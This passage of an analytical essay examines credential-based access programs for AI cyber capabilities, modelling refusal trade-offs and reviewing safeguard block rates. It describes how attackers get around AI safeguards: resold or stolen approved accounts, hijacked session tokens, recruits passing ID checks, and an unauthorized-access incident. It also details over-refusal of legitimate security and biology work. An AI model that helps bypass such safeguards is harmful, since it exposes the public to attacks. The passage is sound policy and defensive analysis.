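L should include only the harm that the answer adds to what an attacker could do anyway. Anthropic applies this idea to Fable 5 by trying to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would be rated severe if it made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The tolerated share therefore falls when a model becomes more capable than other tools and rises when they catch up.

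C also depends on what alternatives the user has. On most interfaces, requests flagged by Fable's classifiers go to the older Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 answers, an honest user loses only the difference in quality between the two models.

Nobody has measured L or C for any real category of requests, but the rule is still useful for working out how a credential changes the decision.

### What a credential does to the odds

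Let a be the fraction of honest requests that come from credential holders, and b the fraction of malicious requests that do. The odds of malice are the number of malicious requests per honest one. Among holders, the credential multiplies these odds by b/a. Among everyone else, it multiplies them by (1 − b)/(1 − a). If a is larger than b, the odds fall for holders and rise for everyone else. A company can't have the first effect without the second, because the two groups together still contain the same number of malicious requests.

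Take an invented example with 10,000 requests for the same exploit, of which 100 are malicious. Holders send 40% of the honest requests and 2% of the malicious ones:

| Group | Honest requests | Malicious requests | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Credential holders | 3,960 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Everyone else | 5,940 | 98 | 1.62% |

The odds fall to a twentieth of their former level for holders and rise by 63% for the rest. Whether this changes any decision depends on how harmful the answer would be:

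| Tolerated share | L as a multiple of C | Best policy without the credential | Best policy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | Answer everyone | Answer everyone |
| 1.2% | 82 | Answer everyone | Answer holders only |
| 0.5% | 199 | Refuse everyone | Answer holders only |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | Refuse everyone | Refuse everyone |

At a tolerated share of 0.5%, the company used to refuse all 9,900 honest requests. It now answers 3,960 of them, but also lets 2 malicious requests through. If refusing an honest user counts as a loss of one unit, the total loss falls from 9,900 to about 6,340. As Wybitul argued, no honest user is worse off, although the public bears the risk from the two attackers.

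At 1.2%, the company used to answer everyone, including all 100 attackers. It now stops 98 of them, but it also refuses 5,940 honest requests, or six in ten, that it used to answer. The total loss still falls, from about 8,230 to 6,100, so the change is worthwhile overall. The senders of the other honest requests gain no new access, and they now have to verify themselves to get the same answers as before.

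Both rows end with the same policy and the same numbers of answers and refusals, so whether the program opened or restricted access depends only on what the company did before.

If the threshold is 0.01%, even the holders' share of 0.05% is five times too high. This explains why some categories stay closed in every tier. Anthropic says that the actions it prohibited for all Fable 5 users are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, but concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading antivirus software. For these actions, C is therefore very small compared with L, but above zero.

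A better credential could open such a category. If a stayed at 40%, b would have to be below about 0.4%, meaning that holders sent fewer than one in 250 of the malicious requests. But stricter vetting usually turns away honest users as well. If holders sent only 5% of the honest requests, b would have to be below about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

### What it would mean to break the trade-off

If a company can't tell its users apart and refuses requests at random, it has to refuse 98% of the honest requests in the example to stop 98% of the malicious ones. With the credential, it can stop the same share of malicious requests while refusing 60% of the honest ones. This is a large improvement, but the company still refuses most honest requests and lets 2% of the malicious ones through.

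Both errors disappear only if every honest request and no malicious request comes from a credential holder (a = 1 and b = 0). The claim in Wybitul's title, that access controls will solve the dilemma, is literally true only in that case.

The benefit is also sensitive to b. If stolen accounts raised b from 2% to 20%, the malicious share among holders would reach 0.5%. The company in the third row should then refuse holders too, so the program would not improve decisions on that request.

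In theory, a free credential cannot increase the smallest total loss a company can achieve, because the company can ignore it. In practice, verification takes users' time and companies' money, so a small improvement may not justify it. The company may also weigh the losses differently from the public, because it loses revenue when an honest user leaves for a competitor, while the victims of an attack bear most of the harm.

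### Who chooses to get a credential

So far, a and b have been fixed numbers, but they depend on who decides to apply. Economists study such decisions as signalling. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can't observe how productive applicants are. A degree can separate more productive applicants from less productive ones even if it teaches nothing, provided that the more productive ones can earn it with less effort.

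Cybersecurity vetting relies on a similar difference in effort. An established testing firm already has certified staff and past reports, while a criminal has to set up a convincing firm and, if it is a smaller one without stronger proof, wait until its registration is a year old to meet Anthropic's rule.

The attacker will compare that cost with the value of the access. A check that keeps criminals away from a mediocre model may not deter them from one that finds flaws worth millions of dollars. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expects adversaries who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get around Fable 5's safeguards. As models improve, a company therefore has to make its checks harder to pass just to keep b from rising.

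Spence also found that signalling can leave every worker worse off. If most workers are productive, employers will pay everyone nearly a productive worker's wage. Once a degree is available, productive workers have to pay for it to avoid looking unproductive, and the others earn less than before. The users in the 1.2% row are in a similar position, except that the requirement that inconveniences them also benefits the public by stopping 98 attackers.

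In related work on voluntary disclosure, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers will assume the worst about those who stay silent. The sellers with the best goods disclose first. This lowers the average quality among those still silent, so the next best have a reason to disclose too, and so on.

A successful access program similarly gives the company more reason to suspect each person outside it. Suppose that honest users in the example keep joining until holders send 90% of honest requests, while b stays at 2%. The remaining requests are then 990 honest and 98 malicious, a malicious share of 9%. For a request with a tolerated share of 5%, the company should have answered everyone when a was 40%, but it should now refuse people without a credential.

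The theory assumes that proof is free and available to everyone who deserves it. Many honest users lack credentials for reasons unrelated to their intentions, so suspecting a particular user who lacks them is often a mistake, even when the suspicion is correct for the group as a whole.

A very small program barely affects outsiders in this way. In June 2026, Project Glasswing had about 200 partners, while Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would likely need the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. By headcount, a is at most 0.1%, although a large partner may send far more requests than one maintainer. At that share, lacking a credential is almost no evidence about a user. If Anthropic's defaults became stricter at that time, the more likely reasons are that a more capable model raised L, or that refusals seemed less harmful because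 blocked professionals could apply for access.

### Did the defaults tighten?

Restrictions on professional security work tightened in the spring of 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes, which monitor a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. Anthropic acknowledged that this would cause friction for legitimate researchers. On April 16, it released Opus 4.7 with classifiers that scan each request before the model can respond, according to AppSec Santa (2026). The security blog jcmunera.pages.dev described Opus 4.7 as the first generally available Claude model with built-in automated cyber safeguards.

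The Cyber Verification Program opened with the same release, but the timing doesn't show that the program caused the blocks. In its launch post, Anthropic said it wanted to learn from the new safeguards so it could eventually release Mythos-class models widely. On that account, Anthropic added the blocks because its models were becoming more capable, and the program was meant to limit the harm the blocks did to defenders.

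The public got access to a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, in June. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the company deliberately conservative at launch and expected some legitimate security work to be routed away from the model. The article gives no block rate. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had routed his routine incident response, detection and basic forensics work to Opus 4.8.

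According to SecurityWeek, at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. This does not contradict Lee's experience, because the figure covers all users and the safeguards affect security professionals most. If security work made up 4% of all sessions, Anthropic could have rerouted all of those sessions and still reported that figure.

Anthropic wrote in its July notes that it expected to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors." This is the clearest link between the default block and verification, and it suggests that the block was a temporary substitute for vetting. But when the expanded program arrived in October, it eased the block only for approved users.

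Other defaults loosened in the meantime. Anthropic said in its July system card for Claude Opus 5 that any user could now search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Access to source code works like a weak credential that comes with the request, because defenders have it more often than attackers do. It is weaker evidence of intent when the software is open source, because anyone can download the code.

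SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Fable 5.1 later got the same exception for source code. In its system card, Anthropic expected far fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It still expected more than Opus 5 had, because it had chosen a wider safety margin for the more capable model. The same program was open throughout, but the strictness of these defaults varied with the model's abilities, which is some evidence that capability mattered more than the program's existence.

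In October, Anthropic said that its public models block most cyber work. This sounds broader than an Anthropic help page from before the change, which listed only prohibited uses and high-risk dual use. Anthropic also seems to have tightened its treatment of malware analysis. In July, it counted reverse engineering of malware and incident response as benign work that Fable 5's classifiers were not meant to block. In October, it warned on a help page that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis for unapproved users, and both reverse engineering of malware and incident response were listed among the work that Defense Access unlocks.

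Anthropic may have decided that some work it once considered benign now requires a credential. Or it may have admitted that its classifiers often stop this work by mistake, and offered approval as a remedy. Either way, an unapproved malware analyst faces the same interruption.

### Refusal rates by access level

OpenAI's completion rates for its August models are the only published figures that compare access levels directly. Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to the completion rate on GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of advanced security requests. In May, OpenAI had said that approved users get "lower classifier-based refusals" but gave no rate.

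These figures show that the highest level of access changes what users get. They do not show that the program makes better decisions, because they leave out who sent the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber would score the same 95% if every user were a criminal. Judging the program requires a and b, neither of which is part of the completion rate.

Anthropic's system cards contain many refusal rates, but they compare models and not access levels. The nearest thing to an exception is the pair Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes in their joint system card as one model with and without the public safeguards. The Opus 5 system card includes results for both through the API:

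| Measure | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Harmful prompts handled without assisting the harm | 96.94% | 97.09% |

Anthropic measured Fable 5's 0.01% refusal rate without the real-time probes it uses in production, and on prompts from 16 policy areas, not just cybersecurity. This helps explain why the rate seems to conflict with security professionals' complaints. The two configurations score alike because the test removed the safeguards that distinguish them.

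Anthropic did test the classifiers separately on examples of harmful security requests, and the Fable 5.1 classifiers caught essentially all of them. But for users without approval, Anthropic's definition of "harmful" includes high-risk dual-use work such as penetration testing. Blocking an unapproved tester therefore counts as a success even if the client has agreed to the test. The result means that such testers face an over-refusal rate close to 100%.

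On purely defensive coding, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. For this comparison, a language model selected the defensive sessions from real traffic to Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Those two models already had cyber safeguards, so the sample may underrepresent defenders who had stopped using Claude for work the safeguards blocked.

The system cards give an idea of how much access helps an honest tester. In one test, models tried to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits. With all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98%. Anthropic says such results reflect what people with cybersecurity access to the model can get. In the public version, Fable 5.1, flagged requests are passed to Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 22 of 250 attempts, or 8.8%, also without safeguards. The real gap could be wider, because Opus 4.8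 has its own cyber safeguards in ordinary use, or narrower, because approved users still have some requests blocked.

Neither company has published the share of legitimate requests it refuses in each tier, how many applicants it approves and rejects, what fraction of honest security work comes from approved accounts, or how often approved accounts turn out to be malicious. Even the companies could only estimate b, since they don't know about the attackers they haven't caught.

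Refusal rates would be much easier to measure, because researchers would not need to know anyone's intentions. If Anthropic gave permission, they could send the 430 tasks that Saebo and colleagues used through an unapproved account, a Defense Access account and a Red Team Access account, and count the refusals in each.

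## Stolen, shared and wrongly granted access

A model refuses fewer requests from whoever controls an approved account, so criminals have good reason to want one. ReliaQuest's *AI Is Making Existing Cyberattacks Faster, Cheaper, and Harder to Detect* (2026) reports that forum users routinely complain about the safeguards on leading models, and that many now prefer open-weight models, which are weaker but more predictable. An approved account would let them use a leading model with fewer refusals. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) adds that attacks through a stolen account are much harder to trace to the attacker.

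An attacker can end up with approved access in three ways:

- **Theft.** Someone takes over an account without the holder's consent.
- **Lending or resale.** The holder lets someone else use the account, as a favor or for money.
- **Mistaken approval.** The company approves someone who doesn't meet its conditions, through its own error or because the applicant deceived it.

A stolen or shared credential still describes its owner accurately, but someone else is using it, whereas a credential granted by mistake is inaccurate from the start. A defense against one of these failures may therefore do nothing to prevent another. Insiders who misuse their own valid access are a separate problem.

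### The Mythos Preview incident

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. They gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

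*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. VKTR adds that the group tried several strategies before one worked.

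Bloomberg reported that the group used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access when the story appeared. The group did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* repeats Bloomberg's description of the use as "building simple websites" and notes that a member claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

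Anthropic confirmed much less. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity affected its own systems or went beyond the vendor's environment. In these statements, the company did not confirm how the group got in, how long it stayed or what it did. The reassuring detail about simple websites therefore seems to rest largely on what the group chose to tell and show a reporter.

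The incident most resembles lending, because one person's valid access helped people who had none, though the published accounts do not establish that the contractor's employee was allowed to use Mythos. Anthropic's choice of trustworthy partners did not prevent this, because the group got in through a supplier.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 partner companies probably had access. A calculation with invented numbers supports him. If each of 3,000 people independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month is 95%. With 75 people, it is about 7%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but he offered no evidence for this beyond the leak itself.

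### The market in ordinary accounts

Most people who steal or resell AI accounts seem to want cheap usage, not fewer refusals. The thefts can still affect access programs, because a thief can take over an approved account the same way as any other.

When a user signs in, the website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in. Malware called an infostealer copies these tokens from infected computers. A thief who loads a copied token into another browser may get into the account without a password or second factor, because the website treats the thief as already signed in.

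Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, a study from September 2026, examined stolen data that someone had released for free on Telegram on August 2. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines, and 164 of these tokens had not yet expired. It also found 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them from OpenAI, and 24 working API keys (strings that let a program use an account) for OpenAI, Google Gemini and two other services.

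Okta judged whether the session tokens were valid by their expiry dates, so providers may already have canceled some that look valid. Its conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens depends on counting Google's, which were on 4,144 machines and give access to all of Google's services. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the machines. The batch was a free sample meant to attract paying customers, and may not resemble what criminals sell. Okta sells identity products and recommends several of them in the study.

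The study also concerns ordinary accounts. Okta did not identify any token as belonging to a member of a trusted access program.

Resellers offer AI access at 70% to 90% below the official price, according to Kirk. Much of this trade involves no stolen accounts. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes sellers who exploit free credits for new accounts and pass customers' requests through a shared pool. The AI company then sees requests from an account whose registered owner has no connection to the person asking. One such service, Poison Claude, accidentally revealed that it had 872 active users. Google Cloud also reports that attackers seek anonymous access to premium models through intermediaries and automated registration. Accounts registered in bulk normally have no special approval, so they get the standard safeguards.

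Criminals are finding it easier to search stolen data for valuable victims. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, November 2026) describes a market where buyers can search by the victim's job, employer and access. A criminal who wanted an AI model to refuse fewer requests could look for penetration testers, who are much more likely than other victims to hold an approved account.

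AI companies can cancel stolen login sessions. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, reported in August that Anthropic had started doing this. Canceling a session ends the thief's access but does not remove the malware, which can copy the new session token after the owner signs in again.

### Trade in approved accounts

ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* provides the most direct evidence that criminals want approved accounts. In one thread, a user described OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as the only stable options. Several others asked how to get such accounts, and one claimed to have paid someone $500. A seller then advertised accounts for $140, later raised the price to as much as $600, and attributed the increase to high demand.

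ReliaQuest acknowledges that it can't fully verify these claims, and it does not document a completed sale. The demand looks real because several people asked, but the supply may not be. In its study of resellers, Okta describes a vendor who offered accounts on an AI video service for $40, made false promises about them and had a history of cheating customers. The advertisement for approved accounts could be a similar fraud.

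If the offers were genuine, the vetting would have added little to the cost of an attack, because $600 for an account is a small expense for a criminal who expects to extort a company. ReliaQuest published its findings in June 2026, before either company introduced its current tiers, and the accounts were for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. A seller today would have to get past stricter sign-in rules.

Sellers also offer accounts that have passed only an identity check. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline*, a post promoting the security company Hudson Rock, shows forum advertisements for such "pre-verified" accounts. These accounts would not unlock exploit development, but they show how a trade in genuine identities can work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports Qian's finding that resellers had recruited real people in lower-income countries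 to pass Anthropic's photo ID and selfie checks. The checks see a genuine document and a matching face, but someone else then uses the account.

A recruit would find it harder to get into a cybersecurity program. Anthropic's lowest tier requires a description of security work, which is a weak barrier because the seller can write it for the recruit, but Red Team Access is closed to individuals.

### Mistaken approvals

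OpenAI's help page for Daybreak says the company corrected a technical issue in its verification process, which it calls "our error", and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. OpenAI emailed affected users asking them to verify again, but does not guarantee that those who reapply will get their access back.

OpenAI does not explain the fault or say how many accounts were involved. It withdrew the approvals, which suggests that it no longer trusted the checks behind them, but this doesn't show that any attacker gained access. Any harm was probably small because Daybreak Blue unlocks little offensive work on OpenAI's newer models, though the same fault in the process for Daybreak Red would have mattered far more.

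The correction also affected people who had done nothing wrong. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user describes losing access without warning after more than a month. According to the thread's title, the new check then found the user ineligible. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two decisions was the mistake.

Applicants can also trick a company into approving them. ReliaQuest found forum users discussing how to defeat identity checks at scale, including with live deepfakes. InfoStealers describes a trade in stolen passports. A company can make this harder by checking facts that a face and a document don't cover, such as whether a professional body lists the applicant as certified.

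### What each defense stops

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added account-security rules to their programs since the summer. Each rule addresses only part of the problem:

| Defense | What it mainly stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Theft of passwords and login codes | Session tokens copied after login, and lending |
| Short-lived API keys, or none | Use of keys that leaked some time ago | Malware still running on the machine |
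| Allowlisted network addresses | Use of stolen access from elsewhere | Misuse from inside the approved network |
| Managed devices | Infection with malware, and use on private computers | Lending by staff who use the approved device |
| Seat limits | Spread of access within an organization | Several people behind one seat |
| Reverification | Mistaken and outdated approvals | Misuse between checks, and lending |

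OpenAI requires individuals to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, and gave existing users until October 1, 2026 to comply. The passkey (the secret that proves who is signing in) must stay on the physical key, so one saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. If a user removes this protection, OpenAI can withdraw the approval, and the user must then repeat the identity check. A user who loses every security key can start recovery with a saved recovery key, but must wait 48 hours to complete it. Support staff can't bypass this process, so a thief can't get in by persuading them to reset the account.

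The rule for individuals does not apply to organization-level access, which has a separate onboarding process. This gap in the published rules is odd because the businesses in Daybreak Red get the most permissive models.

Anthropic currently lets Defense Access users sign in with any second factor and use API keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will require phishing-resistant sign-in with a hardware key or passkey, which nobody can type into a fake website, and will no longer allow static or long-lived API keys. It recommends that customers' software identify itself and receive temporary access instead. Red Team Access and Specialized Access already require phishing-resistant sign-in, and their workspaces on the developer platform stay inactive until an administrator turns API keys off.

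A seven-day key is useless to someone who buys month-old stolen data, but it gives less protection against an attacker who still controls the infected computer and can copy each new key. Hardware keys have a similar weakness. Okta points out that passkeys make it harder to use a password to take over an account but do not stop a thief who has a session token. A newer technique ties each token to one device, so a copy fails on any other. Chrome for Windows has supported it since March 2026, but each website must also add support, and neither company lists it among its program requirements.

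For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a thief who copies a key also needs a way to send requests from inside the customer's network. Anthropic's network rule for its two higher tiers covers only outgoing connections, so it does not stop a thief from signing in from elsewhere.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic also requires malware protection on the organization's devices, which directly addresses infostealers. Anthropic can check some settings itself, such as whether API keys are off, but it relies on the organization's word that the devices are protected.

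The seat limits of 75 and 25 reduce the number of people who can lose or lend access. At the invented leak rate used above, a Red Team organization with all 75 seats filled has a 7% chance of a leak in a month. But the limit applies to each organization separately. Forty such organizations have 3,000 users, so the monthly chance of a leak somewhere in the program returns to 95%.

None of these measures reliably stops an approved user who willingly shares their access. An approved tester can sign in with the right key, device and address, pass every new identity check, and still paste in a stranger's request. The company has to notice that the requests don't fit the tester's work, or make the tester fear losing access.

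### How much misuse the verified group can absorb

Some attackers will get past any set of defenses, but a program can still be worthwhile. In the invented example, credential holders send 3,960 of the 9,900 honest requests and 2 of the 100 malicious ones. At a tolerated share of 0.5%, answering one attacker is as bad as refusing 199 honest users. Answering the holders is therefore better than refusing them as long as they send fewer than about 19.9 malicious requests (3,960 / 199), or about 20% of all malicious requests.

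In general, with H honest and M malicious requests in total, the break-even value of b (the holders' share of malicious requests) is

b = (a × H × C) / (M × L)

where a is the holders' share of honest requests, C the cost of a wrong refusal and L the harm from a wrong answer. The next table shows how the benefit shrinks as b rises. For comparison, refusing everyone would cost 9,900 units.

| Malicious requests through verified accounts | Malicious share among holders | Total loss if the company answers holders only |
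|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05% | 6,338 |
| 5% | 0.13% | 6,935 |
| 10% | 0.25% | 7,930 |
| 20% | 0.50% | 9,920 |

At 20%, the program does slightly worse than refusing everyone. Going from 2% to 20% takes only 18 more malicious requests, and they could all come from one stolen account that a thief resells to several buyers. A low number of compromised accounts is therefore not very reassuring unless the company also knows how heavily attackers use them.

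The limit of about 20 requests stays the same even if the number of attackers changes. Relaxed refusals may attract criminals who would not have bothered to ask an ordinary model. If they brought the total to 400 malicious requests, the program would reach its limit when 5% of those requests came through verified accounts.

Two apparent improvements, a more capable model and tougher vetting, can each lower the number of malicious requests the holders could send before the company should refuse them. If a more capable model doubled the harm from each answered attacker, the limit would be only about 10. If tougher vetting meant that holders sent 5% of all honest requests instead of 40%, the limit would be only two, because fewer honest users would benefit from the company taking the risk. Tougher vetting therefore has to keep out at least as large a share of attackers as of honest users.

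Monitoring raises the limit on the share of malicious requests that can come through verified accounts before the program loses its value. If the company caught half of those requests before answering them, and stopped no honest ones, the limit would be about 40% of all malicious requests. That would be hard to do, because a thief's exploit requests look much like those from the account's owner.

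A company that reaches the limit does not have to refuse every holder. Suppose that half of the holders' honest requests come from accounts with strong sign-in protection, and that these accounts send only 2 of the 20 malicious requests. The malicious share is then 0.1% among the protected accounts and 0.9% among the rest. The company should keep answering the protected accounts and refuse the others, which reduces the total loss from 9,920 to about 8,320. OpenAI's October deadline applies the same reasoning to individuals, though it disadvantages honest users who do not have a suitable key.

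## Who is left out and who decides

An honest user who can't get a credential makes an access program less useful without making it any safer. The company goes on refusing that person's requests, and attackers are no worse off. Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough of their entry rules to show who these users are:

| Who is left out | Published rule | Company |
|---|---|---|
| People in some regions | Daybreak is not available everywhere | OpenAI |
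| Anyone under 18 | Individual applicants must be at least 18 | OpenAI |
| People with free accounts | Applicants need a paid account | Both |
| Independent penetration testers | Only organizations can apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red | Both |
| New or very small testing firms | A firm with no strong proof in its own name must be a year old and employ two certified testers | Anthropic |
| Biologists without a willing institution | The applicant must have authority to apply for an organization | OpenAI |
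| People without an accepted document | Only a physical government photo ID counts | Anthropic |
| People without the right device | Individuals need a certified hardware security key | OpenAI |

A professional tester can usually afford a subscription and a security key, but someone in an excluded region can do nothing to become eligible, and OpenAI's help page does not name the regions. The age limit also excludes teenagers who look for flaws, however skilled they are.

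The rule that only organizations can apply for the higher tiers probably affects more working professionals than any other rule. A self-employed tester does the same job as a firm's employee, but Anthropic's individual tier doesn't cover exploit development. The tester could register a company. Even a new company with a staff of one needs no further proof of its offensive work if it has recent public credit for finding a new vulnerability. Without that credit, it needs a second certified tester and must wait a year. This helps researchers who publish their findings more than competent testers whose results all go into confidential reports for clients. Either way, the company must attest to controls designed for larger firms, such as background checks and limits on outgoing network connections.

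The document rules mostly cause delays. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards from most countries. It rejects expired documents, digital driver's licenses, student IDs and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement license may have to wait until it arrives to apply. Applicants also need a phone with a camera.

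OpenAI's hardware key rule can exclude people who own a suitable key. Individuals must turn on Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI does not offer on enterprise-managed accounts or accounts that use a domain a company has claimed. An employee with such an account has to pay for a separate personal account or persuade the employer to apply. The TrustKey T110 and T120 keys don't qualify.

### Biologists without an institution

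In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, several scientists describe being shut out. A virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the virologist's question about whether the acidity inside cells changes while a virus replicates in them. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States, who had already shown OpenAI an ID, says the restrictions limit half of their work. Another academic worries that the rules will widen the gap between major research centers and countries such as Brazil, where scientists already have less equipment and computing power.

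The posts are anonymous, and people who had no trouble rarely write on such forums, so the thread can't show how common the problem is. But OpenAI's published rules exclude anyone who can't apply on behalf of an organization.

The virologist may have been closer to qualifying than the post suggests, because OpenAI's application form also accepts organizations that have no OpenAI account. Someone with authority would still have to sign for the university and accept liability for misuse on its behalf, and a university that won't pay for a subscription might be reluctant to agree to that.

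Some users also misunderstand the rules. In another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher believed that Trusted Access was open only to people in the United States, but OpenAI's form for its mainline models states no such limit. The confusion may come from GPT-Rosalind, which began as a US-only program. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* still offers an academic plan only to laboratories at US universities. Laboratories elsewhere need an organization with an Enterprise or Business agreement.

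The doctoral student proposed that OpenAI vet individuals each year using a background check, transcripts or grant numbers, published papers, and a questionnaire. This would let in many scientists whom the present rule excludes. It would give OpenAI good evidence of a person's field, but no institution that supervises the work or is held responsible if something goes wrong. The student conceded that background checks would be easy for US citizens and harder for colleagues abroad, so the proposal would leave some of the geographic gap in place.

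### What refused applicants report

The companies publish no figures on approvals, rejections, or how many refusals they later reverse. The public evidence is mainly forum posts.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes getting into Anthropic's program immediately and then failing to get into OpenAI's. Persona, which checks documents for both companies, accepted the researcher's ID each time. A colleague on the same team got in after a few attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected that an earlier application for the wrong type of account had caused the failure. If so, a clerical mistake kept out someone another company had vetted, though OpenAI may have had a reason it did not share.

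The technical error that led OpenAI to withdraw some Daybreak Blue approvals in August produced more such cases. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reports reapplying as the company instructed, being rejected three times and then finding the application page locked. Others describe similar failures. The users cannot find out whether the later rejections were correct.

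In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, OpenAI staff told users that support cannot override or explain a refusal, and that a denied verification "currently does not support retries or appeals". According to OpenAI's current help page, however, applicants can try again if the verification page offers another attempt.

### AI companies as gatekeepers

Professionals who can't get access have to compete with those who can. In June 2026, Axios described AI companies as a new center of power in cybersecurity. Security firms had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also competed on access to models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview.

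Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing, starting with about 50 partners in April. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them, along with the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

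Anthropic said it chose partners based on how much damage an attack on them could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, but it favors large organizations. Outsiders also couldn't check how Anthropic had applied this standard, because the company did not name the new members. CyberScoop learned from sources that they included Netskope, a cloud security company, and Rubrik, a data management company.

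Membership in the program gave companies a valuable tool for finding bugs. CyberScoop reports that Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. A security vendor outside the program could not offer its clients the same tool.

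*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, accepts that Anthropic seems to be trying to act responsibly but objects that a private company is making "unilateral decisions" about which critical infrastructure gets defended first. It argues that Anthropic will overlook something because its staff and expertise are limited, and that the people harmed will have had no say.

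Anthropic and OpenAI also have a conflict of interest, because they sell security products while deciding which other security vendors may use their strongest models. They could favor good customers or keep out rivals. No published case shows that either has done so, but outsiders would struggle to detect it without seeing the applications or the reasons for refusal.

A company that builds a dangerous model has to decide who may use it. Releasing it to everyone would expose people who had no say in the decision, and withholding it from everyone would leave flaws in place that the model could help fix. The company's control over access to that level of capability may be short-lived. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

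Exclusion harms the public less than it harms professionals. People who use Firefox are safer because Mozilla had access, even if they couldn't have got it themselves. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Reviewers examined 1,752 of those rated high or critical and confirmed over 90% as real. These security benefits don't make up for the contracts an independent tester loses to a better-equipped firm.

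### How the companies respond

Anthropic and OpenAI reply that they are widening access. Since October, Anthropic has let individual researchers, bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. Most of them could never have joined Project Glasswing. The program's published entry conditions also replace some of the hand-picking that critics objected to. OpenAI justifies its expansion by its principle of democratized access, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

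Both companies also offer money. In August, Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software, starting with a few large grants. It had already donated $4 million to open-source security groups through Glasswing. OpenAI has committed $1 billion, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can ask for subsidized access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though the company does not guarantee that they will qualify.

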